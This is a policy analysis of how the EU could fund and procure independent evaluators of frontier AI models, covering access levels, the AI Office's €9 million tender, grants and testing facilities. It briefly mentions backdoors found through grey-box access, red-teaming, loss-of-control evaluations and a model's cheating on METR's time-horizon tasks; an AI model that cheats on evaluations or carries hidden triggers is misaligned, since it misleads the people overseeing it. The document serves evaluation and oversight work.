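Providers of frontier models are unusual buyers because they employ experts who can tell a good virology test from a bad one, but they may not want the toughest test. Regulators, business customers and the public struggle to judge the result. The AI Office's proposed scoring of evaluators is a suitable and fairly cheap remedy. A subsidy given out before anyone can tell good assessors from bad ones would support both.

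Good assessment methods can also be too easy to copy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat it, except for techniques unique to one firm. This is good scientific practice, but an assessor that spends €1 million on a method and then explains it to its rivals may never earn the money back. Public money fits this obstacle better than the others here, because the public pays for the method once and every assessor can use it.

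The problem is smaller for tests that have to stay secret, because secrecy also keeps the questions from competitors. Assessors keep some questions private so that developers can't train models on the answers, and some biology questions are too dangerous to publish.

Sharing an invention can be profitable for a company that has something else to sell. Groves and colleagues describe how Volvo waived its patent rights to the three-point seatbelt, designed in 1959, and went on selling cars on its reputation for safety. An assessor that gives away its main test, however, has only its skill in using that test left to sell.

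### Access that money can't buy

An assessor can have excellent staff and full funding and still be unable to do its job, because only the provider can open the model to it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access:

- Black-box access lets the assessor send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the activity of its artificial neurons.
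- De facto white-box access lets the assessor run any process on the model without copying its parameters.
- White-box access is full access.

The level of access determines which tests an assessor can run. With black-box access, an assessor can try to find prompts that get a model to answer dangerous questions. Grey-box access is much more useful for finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, because the assessor can study how small changes inside the model affect its output. With a bigger budget, a black-box assessor could ask more questions but still couldn't examine the model's internals. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have.

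Providers have some good reasons to refuse assessors access. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote evaluation exposes a model to theft and manipulation, including by hostile states. They would prefer assessors to work on the provider's premises but considered this unfeasible in early 2025. Public money can help by paying for secure rooms, vetted staff and software that lets an assessor test a model without being able to copy it. This software is still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute that covered only small models not in commercial use.

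Providers can also refuse for reasons that a secure room won't remove. The UK government mentions companies that put commercial delivery first or don't realise how risky their systems are. A provider may not want an outsider to find a problem.

The European Commission has itself had trouble getting access to a model, as described in The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic to*. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. But after "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, the model behind much of that spring's debate about AI and cybersecurity, the Commission still couldn't say whether it would get access. Among European public authorities, only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which began in August, change its position far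 more than a larger budget would have, since its difficulty was plainly not a lack of money.

Private assessors don't have those powers, and the Code's promise of adequate access binds only its signatories. Partnership on AI expects buyers and the public to put some pressure on developers to open up, but thinks access may also need direct policy action. Its *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends policy frameworks that support access for external assessors. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says a new British consortium will spend part of its first year mapping what information assessors need from their clients. This would help new assessors know what to ask for, but wouldn't give them a right to receive it.

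In the entry model, p is zero if an assessor is refused access. Even if a government paid the whole €3 million, the assessor would have nothing to assess, so the government should settle how a new assessor will get access before funding one.

### Money that is already arriving

Private and philanthropic money weakens the case for subsidies. METR and Vals AI have both raised tens of millions of dollars, and Britain had hundreds of assurance firms before its government announced an £11 million fund for new methods.

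The entry model also assumes that the assessor is a business seeking a 10% return, but several of the best-known evaluators are non-profits. A donor worried about engineered pandemics may be willing to cover a loss of €0.95 million to get a better test. Where such donors exist, a public grant could simply replace their money.

External evaluation would probably continue without EU funding, then, but Europe may not have enough of it. Donors choose which risks and organisations to support, and they don't have to cover all four of the Code's risks or fund evaluators in Europe. Investors need the evaluators they back to have paying customers.

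Insurers might eventually create demand for assessments at no public cost by charging less to companies with a good independent assessment. Partnership on AI expects this in the long run, but thinks insurers first need a more developed assurance field. Wahl, whose company would gain from a faster change, concedes that methods for measuring AI risk are still maturing.

### Would a legal duty be enough?

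Perhaps governments should just make assessment compulsory and let assessors respond. An audit specialist interviewed for a July 2025 paper by Groves and colleagues proposed mandatory annual audits in 2027, which would leave a couple of years "to build up the ecosystem". Tlaie and Farrell accept that the infrastructure for external assessment doesn't exist yet, but see this as a reason to act quickly, before poor practices become normal, and to begin with frontier models and high-stakes uses.

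The entry model supports the case for a firm duty to commission assessments instead of a subsidy. If an assessor is certain that demand will begin in three years, it expects to gain €0.42 million without a subsidy, and it would still break even with a wait of more than four years. Under such a duty, the companies that create the risk pay for the assessments, and taxpayers pay only for enforcement. Anyone who proposes a subsidy should therefore have to explain why a duty wouldn't attract enough assessors more cheaply.

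A duty to be assessed creates customers for assessors in general, but a particular newcomer may still get none. Another interviewee thought the auditing rules in the EU's Digital Services Act were so demanding that only very large firms could meet them, and said the market had mostly gone to the Big Four accounting and consulting firms. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the incentives.

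A legal duty to undergo audits also affects what assessors learn to do. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies how to measure bias. Several interviewees considered this inadequate, and one pointed out that the audit doesn't test whether the tool is accurate. Brundage and colleagues expect a duty to encourage corner-cutting if it takes effect before there are enough competent assessors.

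Above all, the firm has to believe that the duty will take effect. The Digital Omnibus delayed part of the high-risk rules by 16 months. A delay of that length would cost the illustrative firm about €0.3 million if it had expected demand in one year with probability 0.6. After one postponement, investors will reasonably allow for the possibility of another.

The Code's duty is too weak to make demand certain (p = 1). Immediately ending the exemption for providers that search for evaluators without success could delay releases because there are too few evaluators, or push providers towards bad ones. The AI Office could still make demand more certain by checking strictly how hard providers have searched. If this raised the illustrative firm's estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.7, with demand one year away, the subsidy it needs to break even would fall from €0.52 million to about €0.11 million.

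## What can public procurement do?

A government can make demand for assessors more certain by becoming a customer itself. The AI Office did this in 2025 with a tender worth about €9 million. It has since hired several experienced evaluators and some large consultancies, which supply expertise it needs to enforce the AI Act. But the contracts are too small to pay for many new assessors, and the winner of the largest one was not publicly known until 14 months after bidding closed.

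### The €9 million tender

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported the plan in spring 2025, before the AI Office was ready to accept bids. The budget was €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Suppliers can bid for each lot separately, so a group of virologists could compete for the work on biological weapons without expertise in cyberattacks.

*Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro, dates the formal notice to 10 July 2025 and gives a slightly higher value of €9.33 million. According to *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025), the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by 25 August. Bidders therefore had about six and a half weeks over the summer.

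The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, shares its title with the law that the contractors help to enforce. Five of the lots each deal with one kind of risk. Four of these match the Code's four listed risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The fifth lot covers "sociotechnical" risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech. The tasks are similar in all five:

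- Hold workshops with the AI Office on how a model could cause harm, and set thresholds for judging the risk.
- Develop new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission.
- Fit existing public evaluations into the same framework.
- Write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments.
- Carry out complex evaluations on demand, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and uplift studies (measuring how much better people do a task with AI help).
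- Brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

These tasks build on one another. Suppose a workshop on biological risk concludes that novices mostly fail because they can't work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. The contractor could then look for a public test of that skill, write private questions to fill the gaps, and suggest a score above which the AI Office should worry. If a new model exceeded that score, the AI Office could order an uplift study to find out whether novices do better with the model's help. If the AI Office had bought only the test, it would have no good way of telling whether a score indicated danger.

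Lot 6, unlike the others, pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Contractors for any of the five risks could use this testing system. The European Commission cites the lot as an example of how the AI Office is responding to the rapid development of agents.

### Who could bid, and who won

Most of the practical advice for bidders came from SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. He worked for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, and wanted AI safety groups to apply. He wrote that businesses, non-profits and universities could all take part, but each needed at least one significant reference project. His rule of thumb was that an organisation with fewer than 15 people needs a partner, one with 15 to 50 might be able to bid alone, and one with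 more than 50 and three years' history can bid alone. By that standard, even METR, with fewer than 50 full-time staff, is a borderline case.

This was informal advice, and the Commission's notice doesn't make clear how it weighed quality against price. For comparison, the British AI Security Institute bought support for its own evaluations under criteria published on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. Quality counted for 70%, price for 20% and social value for 10%. A low weight for price is sensible because a cheap evaluation that misses a dangerous capability is worth very little.

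FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit that researches AI safety and red-teams models, leads the winning consortium for Lot 1. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as FAR.AI's partners. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN weapons expertise, and Equistamp for building the evaluations. The work will last three years.

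SecureBio will use existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for scenarios those tests don't cover. It will also calibrate the AI results against those of human experts. It had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the Commission is partly buying experience that another government helped pay for.

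The consulting firm Capgemini leads the cyber consortium. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, its partners are Wavestone, also a consulting firm, and LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory. The contract's immediate purpose is to help the AI Office check compliance with existing duties. It does not make technical audits before release mandatory, although ITPro suggests that the project could eventually lead to such a requirement.

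A third consortium works on sociotechnical risks, the subject of Lot 5. The research and consulting firm Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* that it had won the contract. The other members include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis Group had previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Such experience is relevant, but it also gives existing contractors an advantage over newcomers.

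| Lot | Budget (€ million) | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | 1.80 | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber offence | 2.00 | Capgemini, Wavestone and LNE |
| 3. Loss of control | 1.80 | Possibly METR, which has an AI Office contract on this risk |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; leader not known |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | 1.20 | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
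| 6. Testing of AI agents | 1.08 | Not known |
| **Total** | **9.08** | |

The Commission doesn't appear to have published an award notice, which would normally give the number of bids. That number would help in planning the next tender. If only one qualified group applied for each lot, Europe has a shortage of suppliers, and a bigger budget might just raise prices. If ten applied, a second tender could hire capable teams that lost the first.

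### Fourteen months for a cyber contract

The awards took very different amounts of time. Technopolis Group held its first project meeting in January 2026, less than five months after the deadline for bids. FAR.AI announced its award on 2 February, 161 days after the deadline, and SecureBio followed a day later. The cyber award became public only on 5 November, 437 days after the deadline, when *Capgemini soll EU-Projekt zu KI-Risiken führen* (Hancock, 2026) reported it.

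These are the dates the contracts became public. The Capgemini consortium may have signed earlier and waited to announce it. But if it started in November, the AI Office was without its main contractor for cyber risk that spring, when it was trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and during its first three months of enforcement.

Public buyers can move faster than the Commission did. At almost the same time, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), was looking for a contractor to help firms test AI before using it in financial markets. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Support* (2025) lists a tender notice on 8 July 2025 and an award notice two months later, on 8 September. The Commission took nearly seven months from its own notice to the announcement of Lot 1. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission had to award six specialised contracts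 and vet consortia, but a year is still a long time to wait for a test of models that providers replace every few months.

### What the money can and can't pay for

The tender's €9.08 million, spread over three years, is about €3 million a year. If a skilled employee costs €150,000 a year with overheads, this would pay for 20 people across all six lots, before any spending on computers or travel. Six organisations share the CBRN lot, which comes to €600,000 a year, enough for four people. In six months, METR alone raised commitments several times larger than the whole tender.

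In the entry model, the illustrative new assessor was €0.52 million short of breaking even when it had a 60% chance of demand in a year's time. A government contract could close that gap if it left the assessor about €210,000 a year, after running costs, for three years. If the assessor keeps 20% of its revenue, the contract would have to be worth more than €1 million a year. The largest lot pays about €670,000 a year, which Capgemini has to share with two partners.

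A contract of this size won't finance a new assessor by itself. But it provides a reference project for later bids, and the assessor's staff learn what the AI Office considers a good evaluation. It is also a small source of income that doesn't depend on the providers. These benefits matter much more to a small team with few clients than to a firm the size of Capgemini.

The AI Office is mainly buying help for itself, which is a good reason to spend the money even if no new assessor enters the market. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs at technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute. A regulator that can't match those salaries can at least hire some of the expertise by contract.

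### An EU evaluation capacity by 2027

The next purchase may be more ambitious. In its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission promised a dedicated call to establish an "EU evaluation capacity" for AI models. The capacity must cover cybersecurity and could also cover biotechnology and other areas. It would evaluate what models can do and how well their safeguards work, and give early warning of new risks.

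Providers could choose this capacity as an external evaluator to help them comply with the Code, and its findings would support the AI Office's regulatory work. The Commission calls it a "European choice", which implies that providers remain free to hire METR or SecureBio. The Commission also says the capacity won't be a conformity assessment body, the type of organisation that checks whether a product meets legal requirements. A favourable report from it would be evidence for the AI Office to consider, but wouldn't certify that a model complies with the AI Act.

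The plan could make it much harder for providers to use the Code's exemption for those that fail to appoint a qualified evaluator. A provider can hardly claim that it couldn't appoint one if a publicly supported evaluator was ready to take the job. But this depends on the publicly supported evaluator having enough staff to take on several models at once, and on providers having to give it reasonable time and access.

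The action plan also announces a testing platform, separate from the evaluation capacity. The EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will run it so that hospitals, power companies and public authorities can try out AI for defending their systems. Participants will use their own access to the models and pay their own costs. The platform won't assess whether a provider has dealt with systemic risks.

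The timetable for the evaluation capacity is tight. The action plan gives 2027 as the date for supporting its establishment, but the European Commission expects it to be operational that year, according to *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a call opened in January 2027 and moved at the pace of the €9 million tender, the winner would become public between August 2027 and May 2028. The winner would still have to recruit people and set up secure facilities.

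Neither document gives a budget or a legal form. ECO, a Portuguese business newspaper, asked the Commission for details on the day of the announcement but had no answer when it published *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA*. It is unclear whether the call has opened since. The word "call" doesn't settle the legal form, because the EU uses it both for tenders, where it buys a service, and for grants, where it supports someone else's project.

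Under a service contract, the AI Office could demand an evaluation within ten days and refuse to pay for a poor one. A grant would give the assessor more freedom to develop its own methods and look for other customers, but would give the AI Office less control over what the assessor tested and when. Combining the two seems best, with a grant for start-up costs and a contract for the evaluations the AI Office orders.

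### Contracts for faster work

A public body must choose its assessors before it knows which model they will examine, because it cannot write a tender, compare bids and sign a contract in four days, which is how long SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

A framework agreement lets a public buyer select one or more suppliers, agree on terms and prices, and then place orders as the need arises. The European Central Bank signed framework agreements for 36 months, which extend automatically by 12 months unless it decides otherwise (ECB, 2026). For most lots, it assigns each order according to a ranking of suppliers. For one lot, it normally holds a quick competition among the suppliers it has already chosen. It also signed on behalf of other institutions, which can use the same agreements without running their own tenders.

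The AI Office could set up a similar framework with, say, five assessors for each risk. When a provider announced a new model, the Office could send the order to the first assessor on the list and move to the next if that one was busy or had a conflict of interest. National authorities that can't afford their own specialists could order through the same contract. But under such a framework, an assessor founded a month after the selection may have to wait years for the next one.

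A dynamic purchasing system avoids this problem because qualified suppliers can join at any time. The Commission used one to buy €180 million of cloud services in April 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*). The buyer must run a competition for each purchase, so it is slower than ordering from a ranked list. It suits planned work, such as a yearly review of a provider's safety procedures, better than a test in the week before a release.

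Occasionally only one organisation can do the job, and EU law then lets the buyer negotiate with it directly. This is quick, but it excludes other suppliers, and the buyer must be able to justify it. Needing rare expertise isn't enough if several organisations have it. For example, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025) explains that a £720,000 contract to deliver the International AI Safety Report required a technically specialised organisation. In the EU, that explanation would more readily justify a competition with demanding qualification requirements than negotiation with a single supplier.

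### Paying for tools that don't exist yet

Ordinary service contracts work less well when nobody has built what the buyer needs, such as software that lets an assessor study a model's internals without being able to copy the model. Pre-commercial procurement is designed for such cases. The buyer pays several teams to develop competing solutions in stages and drops the weaker ones along the way.

For example, the AI Office could pay five teams €100,000 each for a design, the best three €400,000 each for a prototype, and the best two €750,000 each for a trial with a provider. It would spend €3.2 million in total, but only €500,000 before choosing the best three designs. The teams usually keep the rights to their inventions, and the buyer gets the right to use them. Because the teams can also sell their inventions to other assessors, this form of procurement is better for building a market than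 paying for a tool that only the Commission may use.

Pre-commercial procurement covers only research and development. A buyer that wants the finished tool in quantity must hold another tender, which the developers may lose. An innovation partnership combines development and purchase. The buyer agrees in advance on performance targets and maximum costs, can end the partnership after any stage, and buys the product if it meets the targets. This gives a developer a better reason to invest its own money. But the partnership also ties the buyer to its partners for longer, so it is a good choice only if the AI Office already knows fairly precisely what it wants.

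In both cases a provider has to cooperate. Software for inspecting a model is useless to an assessor if no provider will install it, so the AI Office should get at least one provider to agree to a trial before paying for prototypes.

### Buying only AI that an outsider has assessed

Public bodies also buy AI for themselves, and they could refuse any product that lacks an independent assessment. A tax authority buying a chatbot, for example, might require a report from an external evaluator on the underlying model. The supplier would have to get that report or lose the sale. Public money would create demand for assessors without the government having to choose them.

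The Commission already uses its purchases to influence what suppliers offer. Its €180 million cloud tender was partly meant to encourage suppliers to offer services that comply with EU laws and values, according to EU Reporter. The tender also shows that buyers must word such conditions carefully. The Commission scored bidders on "sovereignty", roughly how far their services were under European control, and later had to publish a clarification after questions about how it had applied the scoring. A requirement that a model be "independently assessed" could cause the same kind of dispute. A supplier might present a management certificate that doesn't cover how its model behaves, and the losing bidder would understandably object.

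EU procurement law already lets buyers ask for a test report or certificate from an accredited body, provided they also accept equivalent evidence. External evaluators don't have an accreditation scheme, so buyers would have to decide for themselves which assessors and tests to accept. The AI Office's proposed scoring of evaluators would be a convenient basis for this.

The cost of assessment is a problem for small purchases. If a hospital pays €200,000 for a chatbot and the assessment costs €50,000, the price could rise by a quarter. If 20 hospitals bought the same chatbot together at that price, the assessment would add only 1.25% to the total. A general duty to require assessments would hurt small suppliers and small towns most, so governments should begin with large or joint purchases and sensitive uses.

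Requiring third-party assessments in individual public contracts would probably help general assurance firms more than external evaluators. Hospitals and tax offices need to know whether a product works for their patients or taxpayers, and each product raises new questions. But the underlying model needs evaluating for bioweapons risk only once, however many authorities buy products built on it. A provider such as OpenAI also won't open its model's internals to win one city's business. A common requirement for all EU institutions would be more effective, especially if they announced it a year or two ahead so that assessors had time to hire.

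### One large buyer

Because the market has only a few customers, the AI Office could end up deciding how everybody evaluates models. The tender pays one consortium per risk to write a standard procedure, and ITPro reports that the cyber consortium aims to standardise adversarial testing. Other assessors will be tempted to copy these methods because the regulator uses them. If the methods have a blind spot, everyone's evaluations may then share it.

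In a young field, there is a serious danger that an official procedure will hide uncertainty by fixing one method of measurement. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A procedure that prescribed one way of counting would have produced a single figure and hidden that uncertainty.

The tender includes some protection. Different consortia handle different risks, the contractors must follow new developments, and the AI Office can order evaluations that go beyond the standard procedure. But two independent teams for each major risk would be better, at least for occasional checks of each other's results. In the cloud purchase, the Commission awarded four contracts partly to avoid dependence on a single provider. Splitting a budget of €1.8 million would leave two weak teams, so a second opinion needs extra money. Reserving €200,000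 a year for repeating important evaluations would be a modest start.

Dependence on one contractor can also develop gradually. By the end of 2028, the AI Office may have three years of tests that only the people who wrote them fully understand. It should require documentation and code that allow another team to run the tests, and check that they do before the contract ends. Lot 6 could help by giving all the contractors a common system for agent tests, although whoever builds it will also be hard to replace.

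### The advantage of being good at paperwork

SamuelK complained that AI tenders worth millions routinely go to the same consultants, who know the bureaucracy well and "win by default". His employer sold help with bidding, so he had an interest in saying that specialists needed it. The known results partly support him. Consulting firms lead two of the three consortia whose leaders are known, but non-profit specialists won the CBRN lot.

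Bidding costs favour large bidders. Suppose a small assessor spends 40 working days on each bid at €600 a day and wins one bid in four. It spends €96,000 for each contract it wins, nearly a third of a €300,000 share of a three-year project. A consultancy with ready-made documents might need 15 days at the same rate and win every second bid, which comes to €18,000 per contract. The requirement for a reference project adds to the large bidders' advantage.

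Consortia are the usual remedy, and Lot 1 shows that they can work. A subcontractor can contribute its expertise while the consortium leader handles most of the forms, though the leader then also controls the budget and the relationship with the AI Office. The Commission could also ask for a five-page outline first and request full bids only from the best four or five candidates. It could pay each of these finalists a fixed sum towards the cost of a serious proposal. Having each finalist evaluate the same small model would also help, because the Commission could then give that work more weight than the written proposal.

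Consultancies may be good at this work. Large ones employ people who test security by breaking into computer systems, and LNE has long experience of measurement. Competence is a greater concern for biological risk or loss of control, where few consultancies have a comparable record.

### Tools that nobody else may use

When the Commission keeps its evaluation tools private, providers can't train their models on the questions, which helps the AI Office enforce the law. But new assessors can't use those tools either, so they must pay to develop their own.

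The AI Office could publish the risk models, reporting templates and scoring methods, but keep the questions secret and release them only once they are no longer useful or dangerous. It could also license the private tools to evaluators that meet its security standards. This would save each evaluator the cost of building its own, though every additional user would make a leak more likely.

Some knowledge will spread anyway, because the contractors' employees keep what they learn and may later use it for other clients. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test existed before the tender and will now serve the Commission as well. The contract determines whether anyone else can use the tests that SecureBio writes for the Commission. If building a European market is an aim, future contracts should at least let the supplier reuse its general methods and software.

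### European or experienced?

The Commission wants more evaluation expertise inside the EU. If it had hired only European organisations for that reason, it would have excluded FAR.AI, and the AI Office might have lost SecureBio's biologists, who already test models for OpenAI.

Organisations from countries without access to the tender could still take part as subcontractors if they passed checks on sanctions and other grounds for exclusion, according to guidance quoted by SamuelK. The Commission also allowed non-European technology when it bought its cloud services. One of the four winning groups uses a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud. ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement* reports that the Commission argued non-European technology can meet its minimum level of sovereignty under a "strict and appropriate"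 framework.

One reason to want evaluators in Europe is that the US government could issue orders that force American assessors to stop working for the AI Office. It issued a similar order in June 2026, when the White House barred Anthropic from giving foreign citizens access to its new Claude Fable model. ECO reports that Anthropic then withdrew the model until the end of the month. But a preference for European evaluators has limits. Under a ban on foreign users, a team of French citizens in Paris couldn't have tested the model, while an American team might still have had access through the developer.

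A better approach is to buy the best available expertise now and require that some of it stays in Europe. A contract could let an American evaluator lead in the first year, provided that it trained European staff, stored sensitive results in the EU and documented its methods. A European partner could take over a growing share of the work in the second and third years. This would cost more than hiring the American team alone, and the European partner might still not be good enough. In that case the AI Office should keep the experienced evaluator, because supporting European industry does not justify a weak assessment of a dangerous model.

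## What can grants do?

A grant can help an assessor prepare to serve customers other than the government. EU grants for AI testing are much larger than the AI Office's €9 million tender, but the main programmes weren't designed to build up third-party assessors. The largest, worth over €220 million, pays for facilities where companies try out robots and software. Another offered €6 million for tools that help companies check their own compliance. Research on American small businesses suggests that grants achieve most when they are small, come early and go to firms that can't raise the money elsewhere.

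### How an EU grant works

The Commission publishes a call describing the projects it wants, and applicants propose how to carry them out and at what cost. The European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024) sets out the terms of a typical call, from the Digital Europe Programme, which was meant to prepare for the AI Act. Applicants had three months, from 29 February to 29 May 2024. A committee with outside experts scored each proposal out of five for relevance, implementation and impact, and a proposal needed at least three on each and ten overall. The Commission planned to sign the agreements in February 2025, almost a year after it opened the call.

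The funding rate is the share of eligible costs that the EU pays. In this call it was 50% for one project and 100% for the other two, but even 100% may not cover everything. Suppose an assessor spends €100,000 directly on a project. It can add a flat 7% for overheads, so at a rate of 100% it receives at most €107,000. If its insurance, management and secure offices cost €25,000, it loses €18,000. At a rate of 50%, it would receive €53,500 and need another source for the rest. The recipient is also not allowed to make a profit on the grant.

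These terms suit a non-profit with a generous donor, or a large firm that can subsidise the project from other work. A small company without such support may lose money on a grant. However, the EU normally pays about 80% of the grant in advance, which helps an assessor that has no cash to hire people before the project starts.

Projects in this call lasted up to two years. Recipients of EU grants generally own their results, so an assessor can keep using a test after the project ends. But this call's security conditions limited the transfer and licensing of results and required recipients to exploit them first in eligible countries, mainly EU members. An assessor could therefore have had difficulty licensing its test to an American partner.

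The same conditions limited who could take part. Applicants had to be based in an eligible country, and subcontractors had to do their work in one. Foreign-controlled companies had to give security guarantees. A Californian organisation such as FAR.AI couldn't have led a project under these rules, although it leads the AI Office's contract on biological and similar risks. Grants with such conditions are better for building European expertise than for hiring the most experienced people available now.

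### Tools that replace an assessor

The 2024 call offered €9.5 million for three projects. The largest, at €6 million, was an "AI Innovation Accelerator" that would develop tools and advice to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to Ideal-ist's *EU AI Innovation Accelerator preparatory action*, the tools would include one for identifying a system's risk category and another for companies to assess their own compliance. Small companies and public authorities would also get personal technical and legal help.

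This is useful for a start-up that can't afford a consultant, but it may reduce demand for third-party assessors, because a company that may legally assess its own system has less reason to pay an assurance firm if it gets a free tool and advice. However, the project had to publish its final tools and materials for anyone to use, so assessors could save some development costs. External evaluators would gain little, because a checklist for high-risk systems doesn't help anyone measure whether a model can assist with a pathogen.

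The Commission also dropped one of its usual award criteria for all three projects: whether a proposal could overcome "financial obstacles such as the lack of market finance". There was some reason to drop it, because compliance guidance is a public good. But in a grant programme for assessors, this criterion would be one of the most important, because an assessor that could get the money elsewhere doesn't need the grant.

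A second project, the €2 million EUSAiR, supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. CSC's *EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI* describes how EUSAiR helps national authorities set up sandboxes and runs pilots with AI companies. The companies take part for free and keep their intellectual property, and a second group was due to join from January to March 2026, according to Futurium, the Commission's discussion platform. The call set a target of at least 60 participating companies. The authority's report on a sandbox test can later serve as evidence in a formal assessment, so sandboxes may make a notified body's work cheaper without replacing it.

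### Testing support for national authorities

The remaining €1.5 million was for a pilot of public testing bodies. Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". If Estonia's authority received a complaint about software that ranks job applicants but had nobody who could test it, it could ask one of these structures to do so, instead of employing its own team for a handful of cases a year. The structures also give scientific advice and develop new test methods.

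Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* lists the pilot's required deliverables: validated test procedures and tools, training material for the authorities, and recommendations for permanent facilities. A 2024 entry with the same title in DevelopmentAid's public funding database lists the pilot as awarded. At €150,000 per employee, the budget would pay for five people for two years, which is enough to develop a procedure but not to run a testing service for 27 countries.

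If the pilot started in February 2025, when the Commission planned to sign the agreement, it would end in February 2027. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*, the duty to designate the structures applied from 2 August 2026 under the original Act. The Commission would have had to choose them six months before the pilot ended.

Article 84 won't create a market for external evaluators by itself. Under the 2024 call, the structures should serve only public bodies, so providers couldn't hire them for the evaluations that the Code of Practice requires. The structures are mainly meant to check AI systems already on the market, such as medical software, and the pilot's tests dealt with the requirements for those systems. Still, an assessor that helped run a structure would gain experience and independent income, as it would from a contract with the AI Office.

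### €220 million for test facilities

The four sectoral Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) are the EU's largest investment in testing AI. They cover farming and food, health, manufacturing, and cities. The EU and member states fund them jointly, with budgets of €40 million to €60 million each and more than €220 million in total, according to the European Commission. Each is a network of existing sites, such as hospitals and experimental farms, where a company can try out a nearly finished product. For example, a maker of weeding robots could test them in muddy fields.

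Some of this work is close to third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025) describes how the French testing laboratory LNE, which also works on the AI Office's cyber contract, helped Median Technologies, a French company whose AI analyses medical images for signs of cancer. LNE reviewed the company's design documents, risk analysis and evaluation plan and identified missing information, which the company could then add before seeking certification.

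By the end of 2024, the facilities had supported 311 users, 53 of them small or medium-sized companies. The EU and its partners had by then committed €189.7 million, or about €610,000 per user. That figure overstates the cost per user, because many sites were new and will serve other users for years. The programme had passed its target of €180 million in joint investment, but the Commission had no systematic data on how much users benefited or how many went on to adopt AI.

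The small companies that use a TEF also get a subsidy. According to Charité's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, a copy of the Commission's guidance published by the Berlin university hospital, small and medium-sized companies pay nothing and larger ones pay a list price. In practice the discount varies, and Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future* describes services at no or reduced cost. The subsidy attracts users, but it also makes it harder for a private laboratory to sell the same test for €20,000, so public money can crowd out an assessor's sales as well as its investors.

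The guidance requires each facility to plan how it will continue after EU funding runs out. A facility that has mostly worked for free can't tell from its booking figures how many users would pay. It could find out by making the first test free, then charging half price for the second and full price for the third. If nearly everyone left after the free test, the facility would have a strong reason to change its services before the grant ended.

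None of the four facilities deals with general-purpose models themselves. The Digital Europe Programme for 2025 to 2027 will upgrade existing facilities so they can validate applications of generative AI, according to the European Commission (2025). Testing a hospital chatbot would fit this description better than testing whether the model behind it can help design a virus.

A shared facility could still suit external evaluators, who need secure rooms and computers but mostly don't have enough work to keep them in use. The middle estimate of demand was 42 engagements a year at 20 business days each. Even if every engagement needed a secure room throughout, that would be only 840 room-days, which four rooms could just about provide in 220 working days. A few more would be wise because model releases come in clusters. But if ten assessors each had their own room, most of the rooms would be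 empty most of the time. A grant for one or two shared facilities would therefore save a good deal of money, as long as model providers trusted the facilities with unreleased models and assessors could keep their secret tests from each other.

### The calls open in late 2026

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, is a plausible source of funding for evaluation methods. On 17 November 2026, the European Commission opened two calls worth €297 million in total, according to its *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond*. Four AI topics share €107 million of this. They cover frontier AI with safety by design, robots, faster adoption in key industries, and European AI for use in poorer countries.

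The announcement doesn't mention independent evaluation of frontier models. The topic on safety by design comes closest, but its title suggests that it funds the development of safer AI. An assessor could join such a project to test the resulting model, which would bring it funding and good access. But the assessor would then be the developer's partner, and might struggle to qualify as independent if the model ever needed an external evaluation under the Code.

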